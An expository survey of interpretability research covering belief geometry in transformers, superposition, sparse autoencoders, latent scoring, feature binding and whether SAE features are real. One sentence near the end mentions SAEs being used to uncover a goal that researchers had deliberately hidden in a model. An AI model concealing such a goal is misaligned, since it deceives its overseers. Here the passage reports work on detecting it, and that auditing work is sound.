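Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined how transformers update beliefs in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. Exact updating is sequential because each belief depends on the previous one, but attention processes all earlier symbols at once. They found that attention adds a separate correction for each symbol, and that corrections shrink with distance. In the two-state example, after two 1s, the latest 1 would raise the belief in A by 0.24 and the earlier one would raise it by 0.144, bringing it to 0.884 instead of the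 correct 0.78. A long run of 1s would push it above 1. In their one-layer transformer, the activations after attention formed a different fractal from the ideal beliefs, and the feedforward block then transformed it into the correct one. They derived the intermediate fractal and the attention weights from the data source, which is better evidence about the mechanism than a regression on the final activations.

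### Sources made of several parts

A belief about a source with many parts can require many dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent sources, three like Mess3 and two of the quantum kind, into a single stream with 432 symbols. Each symbol stood for one combination of the five outputs, but nothing in the training data revealed this. A joint belief about all five sources needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. The separate beliefs lose no information if the sources stay independent once the symbols are known.

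The trained transformers represented a separate belief about each source. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, close to the 10 predicted for separate beliefs and far from the 135 predicted for a joint belief. The same was true of networks with a 480-dimensional residual stream, which had ample room for the joint belief. When the researchers varied one source at a time, the dimensions for the five sources added up to 14, and the space they jointly spanned had 12, so the sources shared few directions. Each belief occupied roughly a plane, so a search for one direction per concept would split it up.

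In a further test, they replaced some symbols with random ones. This links the beliefs about the sources, because a symbol that is implausible for one source is probably noise and so reveals less about the other four. Keeping the beliefs separate now loses information, but the networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% noise they stayed close to that number, and with more noise they gradually added dimensions. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards separate parts. The order of learning alone cannot show whether this bias is specific to parts or reflects a general tendency to learn simple regularities first.

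### Evidence about a hidden cause

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) tested whether beliefs carry over to new cases and whether networks use them. Each group of three symbols in their data had a cause, which was positive or negative, and two effects, which each matched the cause with probability p. The symbols came in random order, so a network often had to infer the cause from its effects. Each of three contexts had its own symbols and its own p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). For one context, training never included predicting the cause after both effects.

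With p = 0.8, one positive effect makes the odds of a positive cause 4 to 1. Two positive effects make them 16 to 1, and two effects that disagree cancel out. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. After attention, the networks' belief about the cause was either positive, negative or zero, so it encoded the direction of the evidence but not the amount. The final normalisation step, which rescales the activations, produced most of the difference between one effect and two. The activation vector was shorter after two effects than after one, so rescaling amplified the belief more. In the context with the missing training cases, the vector shrank only 67% as much as in the others, and the networks' predictions from two agreeing effects were too cautious.

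The researchers then changed the belief directly. Suppose this change, made after one effect, raises the probability of a positive cause to 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other effect is positive should become 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The two predictions shifted together approximately as the rule requires. This is evidence that the networks use the belief, though they are thousands of times smaller than even a modest language model.

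### Storing the evidence instead of the belief

A network can also give the right answers without such a belief. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that small transformers' uncertainty about the next symbol almost exactly matched an ideal observer's on sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training. The errors grew gradually on sequences of 30 and 50. Different kinds of internal state could produce this match in behaviour.

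Suppose one thermometer reads 20 degrees with an error variance of 1, and a worse one reads 24 degrees with a variance of 4. Without other information, the best estimate weights each reading by the inverse of its variance:

(1 × 20 + 0.25 × 24) / 1.25 = 20.8 degrees,

with a variance of 1/1.25 = 0.8. These two numbers describe the *posterior*, the probabilities after seeing the evidence. A network that keeps only the posterior cannot distinguish this case from readings of 21 and 20 degrees, which give the same result. A "copycat" network that simply stores the readings and their variances can, but a powerful probe could compute the posterior from its state just as well.

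Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, use the term *readout fallacy* for concluding from such a probe that the network itself represents the posterior. Their *functional information bottleneck* keeps the original information bottleneck's two requirements, that a representation retain what matters for the task and discard the rest, but tests them with probes instead of mutual information. One probe is trained to recover the posterior from the hidden layer, and another to recover the inputs. In a strong probabilistic representation, the first succeeds and the second fails.

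They trained networks on three tasks: combining two noisy cues about one quantity, estimating the sum of two quantities, and tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. For comparison, they built one network that copied its inputs and another that encoded only the posterior. The trained networks' answers were close to Bayes-optimal, but none had a strong probabilistic representation. In the first two tasks, the posterior was easy to recover, but the inputs were also about as easy to recover as from the copying network, so the trained networks had reformatted the inputs without compressing them.

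In the tracking task, recurrent networks with 13 hidden units discarded some information about older measurements, but much less than an ideal tracker would. Their posteriors were also harder to recover than those in either comparison network. Both results got worse during training. Even networks with only five hidden units did not develop compact beliefs.

This study undermines claims that rest on a powerful probe, but it does not overturn the results for Mess3. A linear probe of a copycat's stored symbols could only sum a separate contribution from each symbol, and such a sum cannot reproduce the belief fractal. Kalburge and Lengyel also define a weak probabilistic representation as one from which a linear probe can extract the posterior, even if it keeps other information. Their networks met this standard only in some tasks, while the transformers trained on Mess3 seem to meet it. This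 may be partly because Kalburge and Lengyel's training rewarded accurate point estimates, whereas next-symbol prediction rewards accurate probabilities. Kalburge and Lengyel have not yet applied their test to transformers.

The strong standard may also be unsuitable for language models, which can benefit from keeping details of a text that might matter later. Because an exact belief can identify the whole history, the result depends on how powerful the input probe is. A network that keeps its inputs could still use a posterior, and an intervention like Mohammadpour and Franke's tests this more directly.

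### When nobody knows the source

Belief geometry requires no names for units or directions. Researchers can number the hidden states of Mess3 in any order, because reordering them only rotates or reflects the triangle. But they have to know the source. The 2024 experiments by Shai and colleagues used at most five hidden states and three symbols, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. In principle, a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can describe any body of text, so the theory still applies, but it doesn't predict a particular shape without the source's probabilities. The full simplex for natural language would also have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could store its beliefs only in compressed form.

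One way around this is to add a known variable to ordinary-looking text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) pushed a language model's activations in one of eight directions while it wrote 400,000 short documents. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A second transformer, trained only on the text, learned to track the hidden variable. A linear probe recovered an ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the current direction correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

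A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from identifying the current direction rather than from having learned the ring. The advantage over the control disappeared before the first switch in each document, where having learned the ring doesn't help. The average activations for the eight directions also fitted a circle better in the true order than in any of the other 2,519 orders. Jerpelea did not test whether the model uses this circular arrangement, and results from one planted variable are weak evidence about the variables in ordinary language.

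Other researchers choose the variable themselves. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied number sequences with a known mean and spread, and found that language models store beliefs about these two values on curved surfaces. It does not settle whether this holds for natural language, because suitable variables are harder to identify there. *Stories in Space* (2026) tracks a language model's beliefs through a story as probabilities over six emotions, such as fear and surprise, so it again relies on concepts that people have named in advance.

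In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief geometry without first choosing a variable. The method takes the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model, groups those with related directions, and checks whether each group's activity fills a simplex. On an artificial source with five parts, it recovered all five beliefs, with an average R² of 0.61. In one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B, it found 13 candidate groups, compared with three for random groupings of the same features.

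A group of features can fill a triangle without representing a belief, for instance if each feature covers a different region. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. It did for five of the 13 candidates, either near the corners or in the interior, and for none of the three random groups. This difference could be due to chance, because if five of 16 groups pass, three groups picked at random will include none of them about 29% of the time. Because the position combines several features, a group that merely mixes several distinctions could also pass, and Levinson acknowledges this possibility for the group with the clearest result.

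Pushing the model's activations towards a chosen corner was inconclusive, because random groups and most candidates had overlapping scores. The best candidate scored 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the best random group. Its corners seemed to correspond to third-, first- and second-person text, but the language model judging the results could hardly recognise the second-person corner. Levinson regards the findings as preliminary and argues that confirming them would require datasets of natural text with reliable labels for the hidden variable, which do not yet exist.

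## Features as concept-like units

Levinson searched for belief geometry among features that a sparse autoencoder had already found. Most feature-based research looks for something simpler, treating each feature as the network's version of a word, naming it, and describing an internal state by listing the active features. This approach works only if features behave somewhat like symbols.

A word such as "red" has one stable meaning, which people reuse in many contexts. They also combine it with other words, so someone who knows "red" and "square" can understand "red square". A unit in a network can have some of these properties without the rest. One that responds to both cats and cars is active in many contexts but has no single meaning, while one that responds only to the word "the" in mathematical prose has a precise meaning but is of little use elsewhere. A set of units with stable, reusable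 meanings may still not show how the things they represent are combined.

### Neurons and directions

The oldest candidate for such a unit is the single neuron. Some neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 clearly respond to curves of a particular orientation. But another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, point out. In a small language model they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. (Some recent work argues that neurons are easier to read than these examples suggest.)

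Training can favour polysemantic neurons even when monosemantic ones are available. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on/off neuron and four equally likely kinds of text, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for the first kind, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of 3/4 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits. If it fires for two kinds, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is only 1 bit.

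The next candidate is a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent features as directions in the space of activations. An internal state is then a weighted sum

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. A clean neuron is the special case in which the direction involves only one unit. In a transformer's residual stream there is no reason to expect this case, because one could rotate all the activations, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a network with the same outputs.

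The best-known evidence for the linear representation hypothesis comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", but this evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word vectors got 75% of such analogies right on the usual test and less than 30% on a larger one. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, also has counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some place numbers on a spiral. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because a counterexample shows only that one feature is not a direction.

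Lee and colleagues want researchers to name one feature, one layer, one model and one dataset in each claim, and to specify whether a linear reader can extract the feature or whether the model uses it. That would help, but it doesn't settle what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining a feature as "a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron", and admit that this definition is slightly circular.

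### Superposition

If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 512 units could hold only 512 features. The *superposition hypothesis* says that networks store more by letting directions overlap. The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), W₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

To read a feature from a state, one multiplies the state by the feature's direction, number by number, and adds the products. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, so that the state is (1, 0). The reading for feature 1 is 1, as it should be. The reading for feature 2 is

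1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −0.5,

and feature 3 also reads −0.5, although neither is present. These false readings are *interference*. Here they are easy to remove, because a ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves 1, 0 and 0.

When features 1 and 2 are both present, the state is (1/2, √3/2) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU still picks out the right features, but at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the state is the same as when none are present. Superposition therefore works only if features are *sparse*, meaning few are present at a time.

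Elhage and colleagues saw this dependence in small networks trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they interfere by about +0.31, which a ReLU alone does not remove. The experiment shows that superposition can arise in training, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

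Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k features are present at a time, the number of dimensions required grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, so a slightly larger space can hold many more features. The requirement also grows roughly in proportion to k if any decoder is allowed. If the decoder must be linear, it grows roughly with k², so doubling the number of features present at once about quadruples the dimensions required. A network can therefore store features as directions that no linear probe can read accurately.

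Feature directions can overlap because the concepts are related, as well as because a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rock", "paper" and "scissors", whose directions might form a triangle in a shared plane because each concept is defined by its relation to the other two. A list of three separate directions omits this arrangement.

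### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Superposition makes the directions hard to find, since they need not line up with neurons and there may be many more of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a set of directions from recorded activations. Its *encoder* turns a state x into a long list of strengths, and its *decoder* tries to rebuild the state from them:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_D(x)d_D

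Training adjusts the encoder weights W_e, the constants b and c, and the D directions dᵢ, each of length 1. Researchers call the entries of f(x) *latents*, and the full set of directions the *dictionary*. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_D(x)).

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity term, which is λ times the total strength of the latents. Without it the problem has no unique answer. In the triangle, strengths of 1, 1 and 0 produce exactly the same state as strengths of 2, 2 and 1. The sparsity term is 2λ for the first set of strengths and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first.

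The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate every strength, because when one latent with true strength a is active, the loss is lowest at a − λ/2. And if the dictionary had room for a fourth direction pointing at (1/2, √3/2), a single latent for "features 1 and 2 together" would incur a penalty of only λ. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents, which removes this underestimation but still favors combined latents.

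Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation patterns from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Arabic script accounts for 98% of tokens when the latent is strongly active and 25% when it is barely active. No neuron responds similarly, and the one whose activity tracks the latent best responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

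### Naming latents and scoring the names

Bricken and colleagues used the language model Claude to label latents because 131,072 were too many to label by hand. Claude was given snippets of text on which a latent was active and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict how active the latent would be on each token of new snippets. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activity over 540 tokens, and latents scored clearly higher than neurons. One of the researchers also rated samples from latents and neurons without knowing which were which. On a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable, the median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

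Some tests use less compute by having a language model predict only whether a snippet, or a highlighted token in it, activates the latent. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), people read an explanation and two similar texts, then choose which text activates the latent.

All these scores depend on the explanation as well as the latent, so a poor score may only mean that Claude described a good latent badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by removing the explanation. A judge sees five snippets, four that activate a latent and one intruder that does not, and must find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On 56 latents from a small language model, the two researchers, acting as judges, found the intruder 65% of the time. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude's scores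 for the same latents had a correlation of 0.85 with the human scores.

This method still treats latents as units but doesn't require naming them. A latent passes if people can recognise what its examples have in common, even if they can't put it into words. The method also allows a more direct test of stable meaning. Paulo and Belrose chose five snippets that all activated the same latent, four at one level of strength and one at another. If a latent simply marked one concept as present or absent, strong and weak examples would look alike and the judge would have to guess. Instead, Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among strong ones 51% of the time. If the latent measured the degree of something, such as how angry a text is, a strong example among weak ones should be just as easy to spot, but the model found it only about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. The results rule out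 that most of these latents simply mark one concept as present or absent. Paulo and Belrose think that some probably do measure degree, though they saw no clear evidence of it. In the original test, judges also found the intruder more often than chance even when the other snippets activated the latent only weakly.

The available scores also disagree about which latents are good. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that standard interpretability measures for image SAEs do not correlate with one another. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, tested nine measures for language models. They argue that the least possible mixing of concepts can only fall when an SAE may use more latents or make larger errors, so a sound measure should rank SAEs in that order. For one type of SAE, the score based on written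 explanations ranked 89% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% expected from a random measure. This is a reason not to treat a high score as proof of a single meaning. It does not justify dropping automated naming, because the argument applies to the best possible SAE under each limit and nobody trained these SAEs to minimise mixing.

### Counting features in bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, bring the two families of methods together by treating features as a code. Suppose a sender wants to transmit an internal state to a receiver who already has the SAE's decoder. The sender only has to report which latents are active and how strongly. Picking one latent out of a dictionary of D takes log₂ D bits, and its strength takes some fixed number of bits B. If L₀ latents are active, the message takes at most about

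L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

For an SAE trained on GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 latents active, the code takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token, with 7 bits for each active latent's strength and 14.6 to identify the latent. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the SAE's advantage because its code is lossy, and the receiver recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations.

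At the other extreme, the dictionary could contain a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one is active at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, identifying the active latent takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 1,999 bits, and the formula gives about 2,006. (Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, which is 7 times 1,999 instead of 7 plus 1,999.) The SAE's description is still shorter, but by much less than the published figure would imply. The stronger objection to the giant dictionary is that the decoder must also be sent. An ordinary SAE's decoder is sent only once, and its size becomes negligible over billions of tokens, but a decoder with an entry for every possible text would be larger than the data.

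Sparsity alone would favour a giant dictionary with only one latent active at a time, but description length penalises needless width. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary to 50,000 latents adds one bit for each active latent, so it shortens the description only if the same accuracy then takes at most 62 active latents instead of 65.

The same trade-off between sparsity and description length applies to *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one dictionary that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. Suppose two concepts occur independently, each 10% of the time. With one latent for each concept, an average of 0.20 latents are active per state, and reporting them takes 2 × 0.469 = 0.938 bits. Using three latents, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both",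 lowers the average to 0.19 but increases the description length to 0.954 bits. If each concept still occurred 10% of the time but they occurred together 9% of the time, the three-latent code would take only 0.60 bits, so the split would shorten the description.

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the description-length criterion to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with equal reconstruction error. In the widest dictionaries the latents looked like whole digits, and in the narrowest like small fragments or blurs. The shortest code came from a dictionary of intermediate width, which also had the most reusable latents. These looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

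Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried to choose SAEs by total information, but found that it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Mencattini and colleagues offer a reason. In a simplified model with three concepts and room for two latents, a latent that merges "smoke" with "fire" reconstructs the states better than a pure "smoke" latent whenever smoke occurs more often with fire than without it. A good code reflects which things occur together in the data, and these combinations may not match the concepts people have words for. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) similarly treats superposition in the network itself as the efficient code for a layer that needs more features than it has units.

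Counting bits can favor groups of directions over single directions as the unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks, so that a block can be active at any point in a small space instead of along one line. If a state uses 10 of 1,000 blocks, each with three directions, reporting which blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while reporting 30 separate directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. Fel and colleagues also count the bits for the strengths, the remaining error and the dictionary. On the image model DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest total. In InceptionV1, a single block covered curves of every orientation, which both the curve neurons and SAE latents had divided into narrow ranges. This fits the finding by Shai and colleagues that a transformer's belief about one source occupies roughly a plane. A block's name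 ("curve") leaves out where in the block the state lies, so a block is less like a word than a latent is.

### Which features belong together

Even a perfect set of feature names might not describe an internal state fully. An image of a red square beside a blue circle and an image of a blue square beside a red circle both contain the features red, blue, square and circle. If an internal state were just the sum of the directions for these four features, the two images would produce identical states. Neuroscientists call working out which features belong to the same object the *binding problem*.

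Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure how far a network solves it. The *feature code* F records which features are present in a scene, and the *object code* O records which combinations are, such as "red square". For an internal state Z, the *binding information* beyond the feature list is

I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z).

The subtraction is valid because the objects in a scene determine its features. F is the same for both images above, so if they are equally likely, 1 bit about O remains once F is known. A state that only adds up feature directions has 0 bits of binding information, and a state that distinguishes the two scenes has 1 bit.

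Huang and colleagues tested DINOv2, an image model that divides a picture into patches and computes a vector for each patch plus one summary vector for the whole. Their pictures contained 18 objects, drawn from eight colours and eight shapes. Once the features were known, 32.9 bits of uncertainty about the objects remained. They trained several kinds of reader on the summary vector and a reader with attention on the patches:

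| Internal state | Reader | Binding information | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | linear | 0.3 bits | 0.8% |
| Summary vector | quadratic | 12.5 bits | 37.9% |
| Summary vector | deep network | 13.9 bits | 42.4% |
| All patch vectors | attention | 31.0 bits | 94.1% |

The linear figure depends on how one does the subtraction. Huang and colleagues subtract the feature information that a quadratic reader finds. If they used a linear reader for both terms, their losses would give about 3 bits, which is still little. The quadratic reader does much better because it can multiply activations together, and it lost only 2.4 bits when the researchers restricted it to building "red square" by multiplying one reading for red by another for square. Reading a list of directions separately would therefore miss much of the binding information in the summary vector.

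The patches do better, probably because most of them show only one object. When an object was present, the attention reader nearly always gave the most weight to the patch that contained it. A separate list of features for each patch could then bind most features to their objects by location.

An SAE could also avoid the problem by learning a latent for every combination. Its many latents for "the" in a particular kind of text are examples. But eight colours and eight shapes would then take 64 latents instead of 16, and we would learn nothing about a red circle from the latent for "red square". The combined latents would restore the missing information, but they could not be reused across combinations the way words are.

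## Whether features belong to the network or to the method

An SAE with 16 latents for colours and shapes and an SAE with 64 latents for coloured shapes can describe the same pictures. Which one training produces depends partly on the dictionary width and the sparsity setting, both of which the researcher chooses. Realists about features think there is still a right description, because the network computes with a definite set of variables and a good SAE recovers them. Their critics think that an SAE imposes one way of dividing the network's states, and that another method could divide them differently and do as well.

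Researchers can test some consequences of realism. If it is true, two SAEs that start from different random weights should learn the same latents, and learned latents should do much better than random directions. Having the network's own variables should also make some practical tasks easier, such as recognising harmful requests. Failing a test would count against realism, or at least against the SAE, but passing them all would not prove it. For example, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, returns the same directions on every run, yet few people consider those directions a network's concepts.

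Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs do not find a canonical set of units, meaning a complete list of features that cannot be divided further. When they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, and it split many latents into parts, including a latent for Einstein that it split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Realists can accept the gaps, since a wider SAE may fill them. The splitting is harder for them to explain, because the wider SAE that fills the gaps also contains more latents that are compounds of others.

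### Training the same SAE twice

In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. About 30% of the latents appeared in both runs.

The share of latents that recur across training runs varies a lot with the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They called a latent stable if both other SAEs at the same sparsity level contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it, or an angle of up to about 45 degrees. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable in SAEs that kept 64 latents active at a time, 56% in those that kept 128, and 3% in those that kept 256. Most latents in the last group hardly ever fired, but only about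 16% of the rest were stable.

An angle of 45 degrees is a fairly close match in 512 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. At the two sparser settings, the matched latents were also active on much the same tokens (median correlation 0.90). The most stable latents had many close neighbours in their own dictionary, perhaps because every run assigns several latents to the concepts that matter most. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated directions to recur most often.

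The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small samples of activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on the language model Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even on the smaller samples, so an SAE can reconstruct a network's states accurately long before its features stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the features will match if (among other conditions) every best solution to the training problem contains the same ones. Whether that condition holds is very close to what realists and critics disagree about.

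The disagreement between runs has some structure. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) trained many SAEs on each model. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, they found that the unstable latents carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction, and that these latents cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur from run to run.

Suppose, for example, that a network stores the time of day as a point on a circle, and an SAE covers the plane of that circle with three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Any point in the plane is a sum of at most two of them with positive strengths. A second training run might learn directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every direction in one run is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, so no cosine exceeds 0.5 and the two runs share no latents under the 0.7 rule, even though they describe the same plane. The plane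 would then belong to the network, while the choice of directions would depend on the training run. Realism would be true of something like Fel and colleagues' blocks but false of single latents.

### A few huge activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the latents that mattered most to the network were less likely than random ones to be found again in another run, contrary to what one might expect. They measured a latent's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much worse the model predicted the next token. In five of their ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 for 50 latents picked at random.

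They traced this to *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few units at a few token positions. Because of them, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of these models lies along a single direction. An SAE that keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents, with no penalty on their strength, can rebuild that direction in endlessly many ways. Let the dominant direction be (1, 0). One latent pointing along it with strength 1 does the job. So do two latents of strength 1 pointing at 60 degrees to either side:

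(1/2, √3/2) + (1/2, −√3/2) = (1, 0).

Both solutions are exact, and the one an SAE learns depends on its starting point. The example also explains why such latents look important. Setting one of the pair to zero leaves the other's sideways component of 0.87 uncancelled, so the model receives a large signal that was never in its activations. Delisle and Tan checked this in four models by removing only the part of each latent outside the dominant direction, which reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

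A penalty on the total strength of the latents favours the single latent, which adds 1 to the penalty, over the pair, which adds 2. On GPT-2, this penalty raised agreement on the top 50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9% and hardly changed sparsity or reconstruction. Delisle and Tan prefer to remove the dominant component from the activations, train the SAE on what remains and add the component back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised agreement on the top 50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

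Most of the instability of the most important latents came from a flaw in the training objective, so critics can no longer cite it as a sign that SAEs find nothing real. However, the latents responsible made up only about 1% of each dictionary, and removing the dominant component did little to stabilize the rest. Agreement across whole dictionaries was still between 44% and 68%.

In the GPT-2 experiment, the penalty increased the number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction from 65 to 1,307 per run, and the share of them that recurred across runs from 3% to 72%. The runs had come to agree on a different way of dividing up the same activations. Agreement between runs therefore shows that a training objective has a definite solution, which can change if the objective changes.

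### Random dictionaries and noisy benchmarks

The dominant direction also distorts variance explained, the most common measure of SAE quality. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the model's activations. But nearly all the interesting content is in the roughly 0.1% of variance that lies outside the dominant direction, and the SAEs left 33% of that portion unexplained.

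Other measures have a different problem. Dictionaries that nobody would call the network's own also do well on them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which either the encoder or the decoder stayed frozen at random values while the rest trained. When language models ran on the reconstructed activations instead of the real ones, the frozen versions harmed predictions only modestly more than fully trained SAEs did. A version whose directions could move a little from their random starting points matched and sometimes beat ordinary ReLU SAEs. When a probe had to recognise a concept from five latents, the frozen versions trailed fully trained SAEs by 3% to 8%.

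This is not very surprising, because the trained encoder still determines when each direction is active even if the decoder is frozen. And if a probe uses the best five latents from thousands, a few will probably correlate with almost any concept. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence for realism. They also don't show that learned latents are arbitrary, because an insensitive test can give similar scores to two very different dictionaries.

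Some of the tests distinguish poorly between SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs. One of its benchmarks checks whether switching off the latents for one category, such as a profession, disrupts a probe for that category and spares the others. Another checks whether switching off latents can remove a bias from a probe, such as one learned from data in which every doctor is male. When Chanin switched off 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With 50 latents, one widely used SAE averaged 0.094 on the category benchmark, but the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single comparison to be reliable.

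Chanin also trained four variants of the same SAE design, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, the variant that scored best depended on the random seed. Anyone who chose an SAE design because it scored slightly higher on a few of these benchmarks may have based the choice on noise.

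Probing with five latents was among the more dependable tests. By Chanin's figures, a difference in accuracy of about 0.01 is reliable. The 3% to 8% lead of trained SAEs over frozen ones is therefore probably real, but it is small for a method that is supposed to have found the network's own variables.

### Practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the results. The team had predicted that a probe using a few interpretable latents would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. SAEs also performed poorly at unlearning, which means removing some piece of knowledge from a model.

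SAEs did better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers used them to discover that language models represent whether they can recall facts about a given person or thing, and to extract a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. Nanda and colleagues conclude that SAEs are a powerful tool for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it.

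This is some evidence against realism. An ordinary probe is trained on labelled examples of the concept it has to detect, while an SAE has to find the concept without labels among everything else in the activations, so an SAE could do worse even if most of its latents were real. But on the realist view, a latent that really was the network's variable for "harmful" should have carried over to new kinds of text better than a direction fitted to one set of examples.

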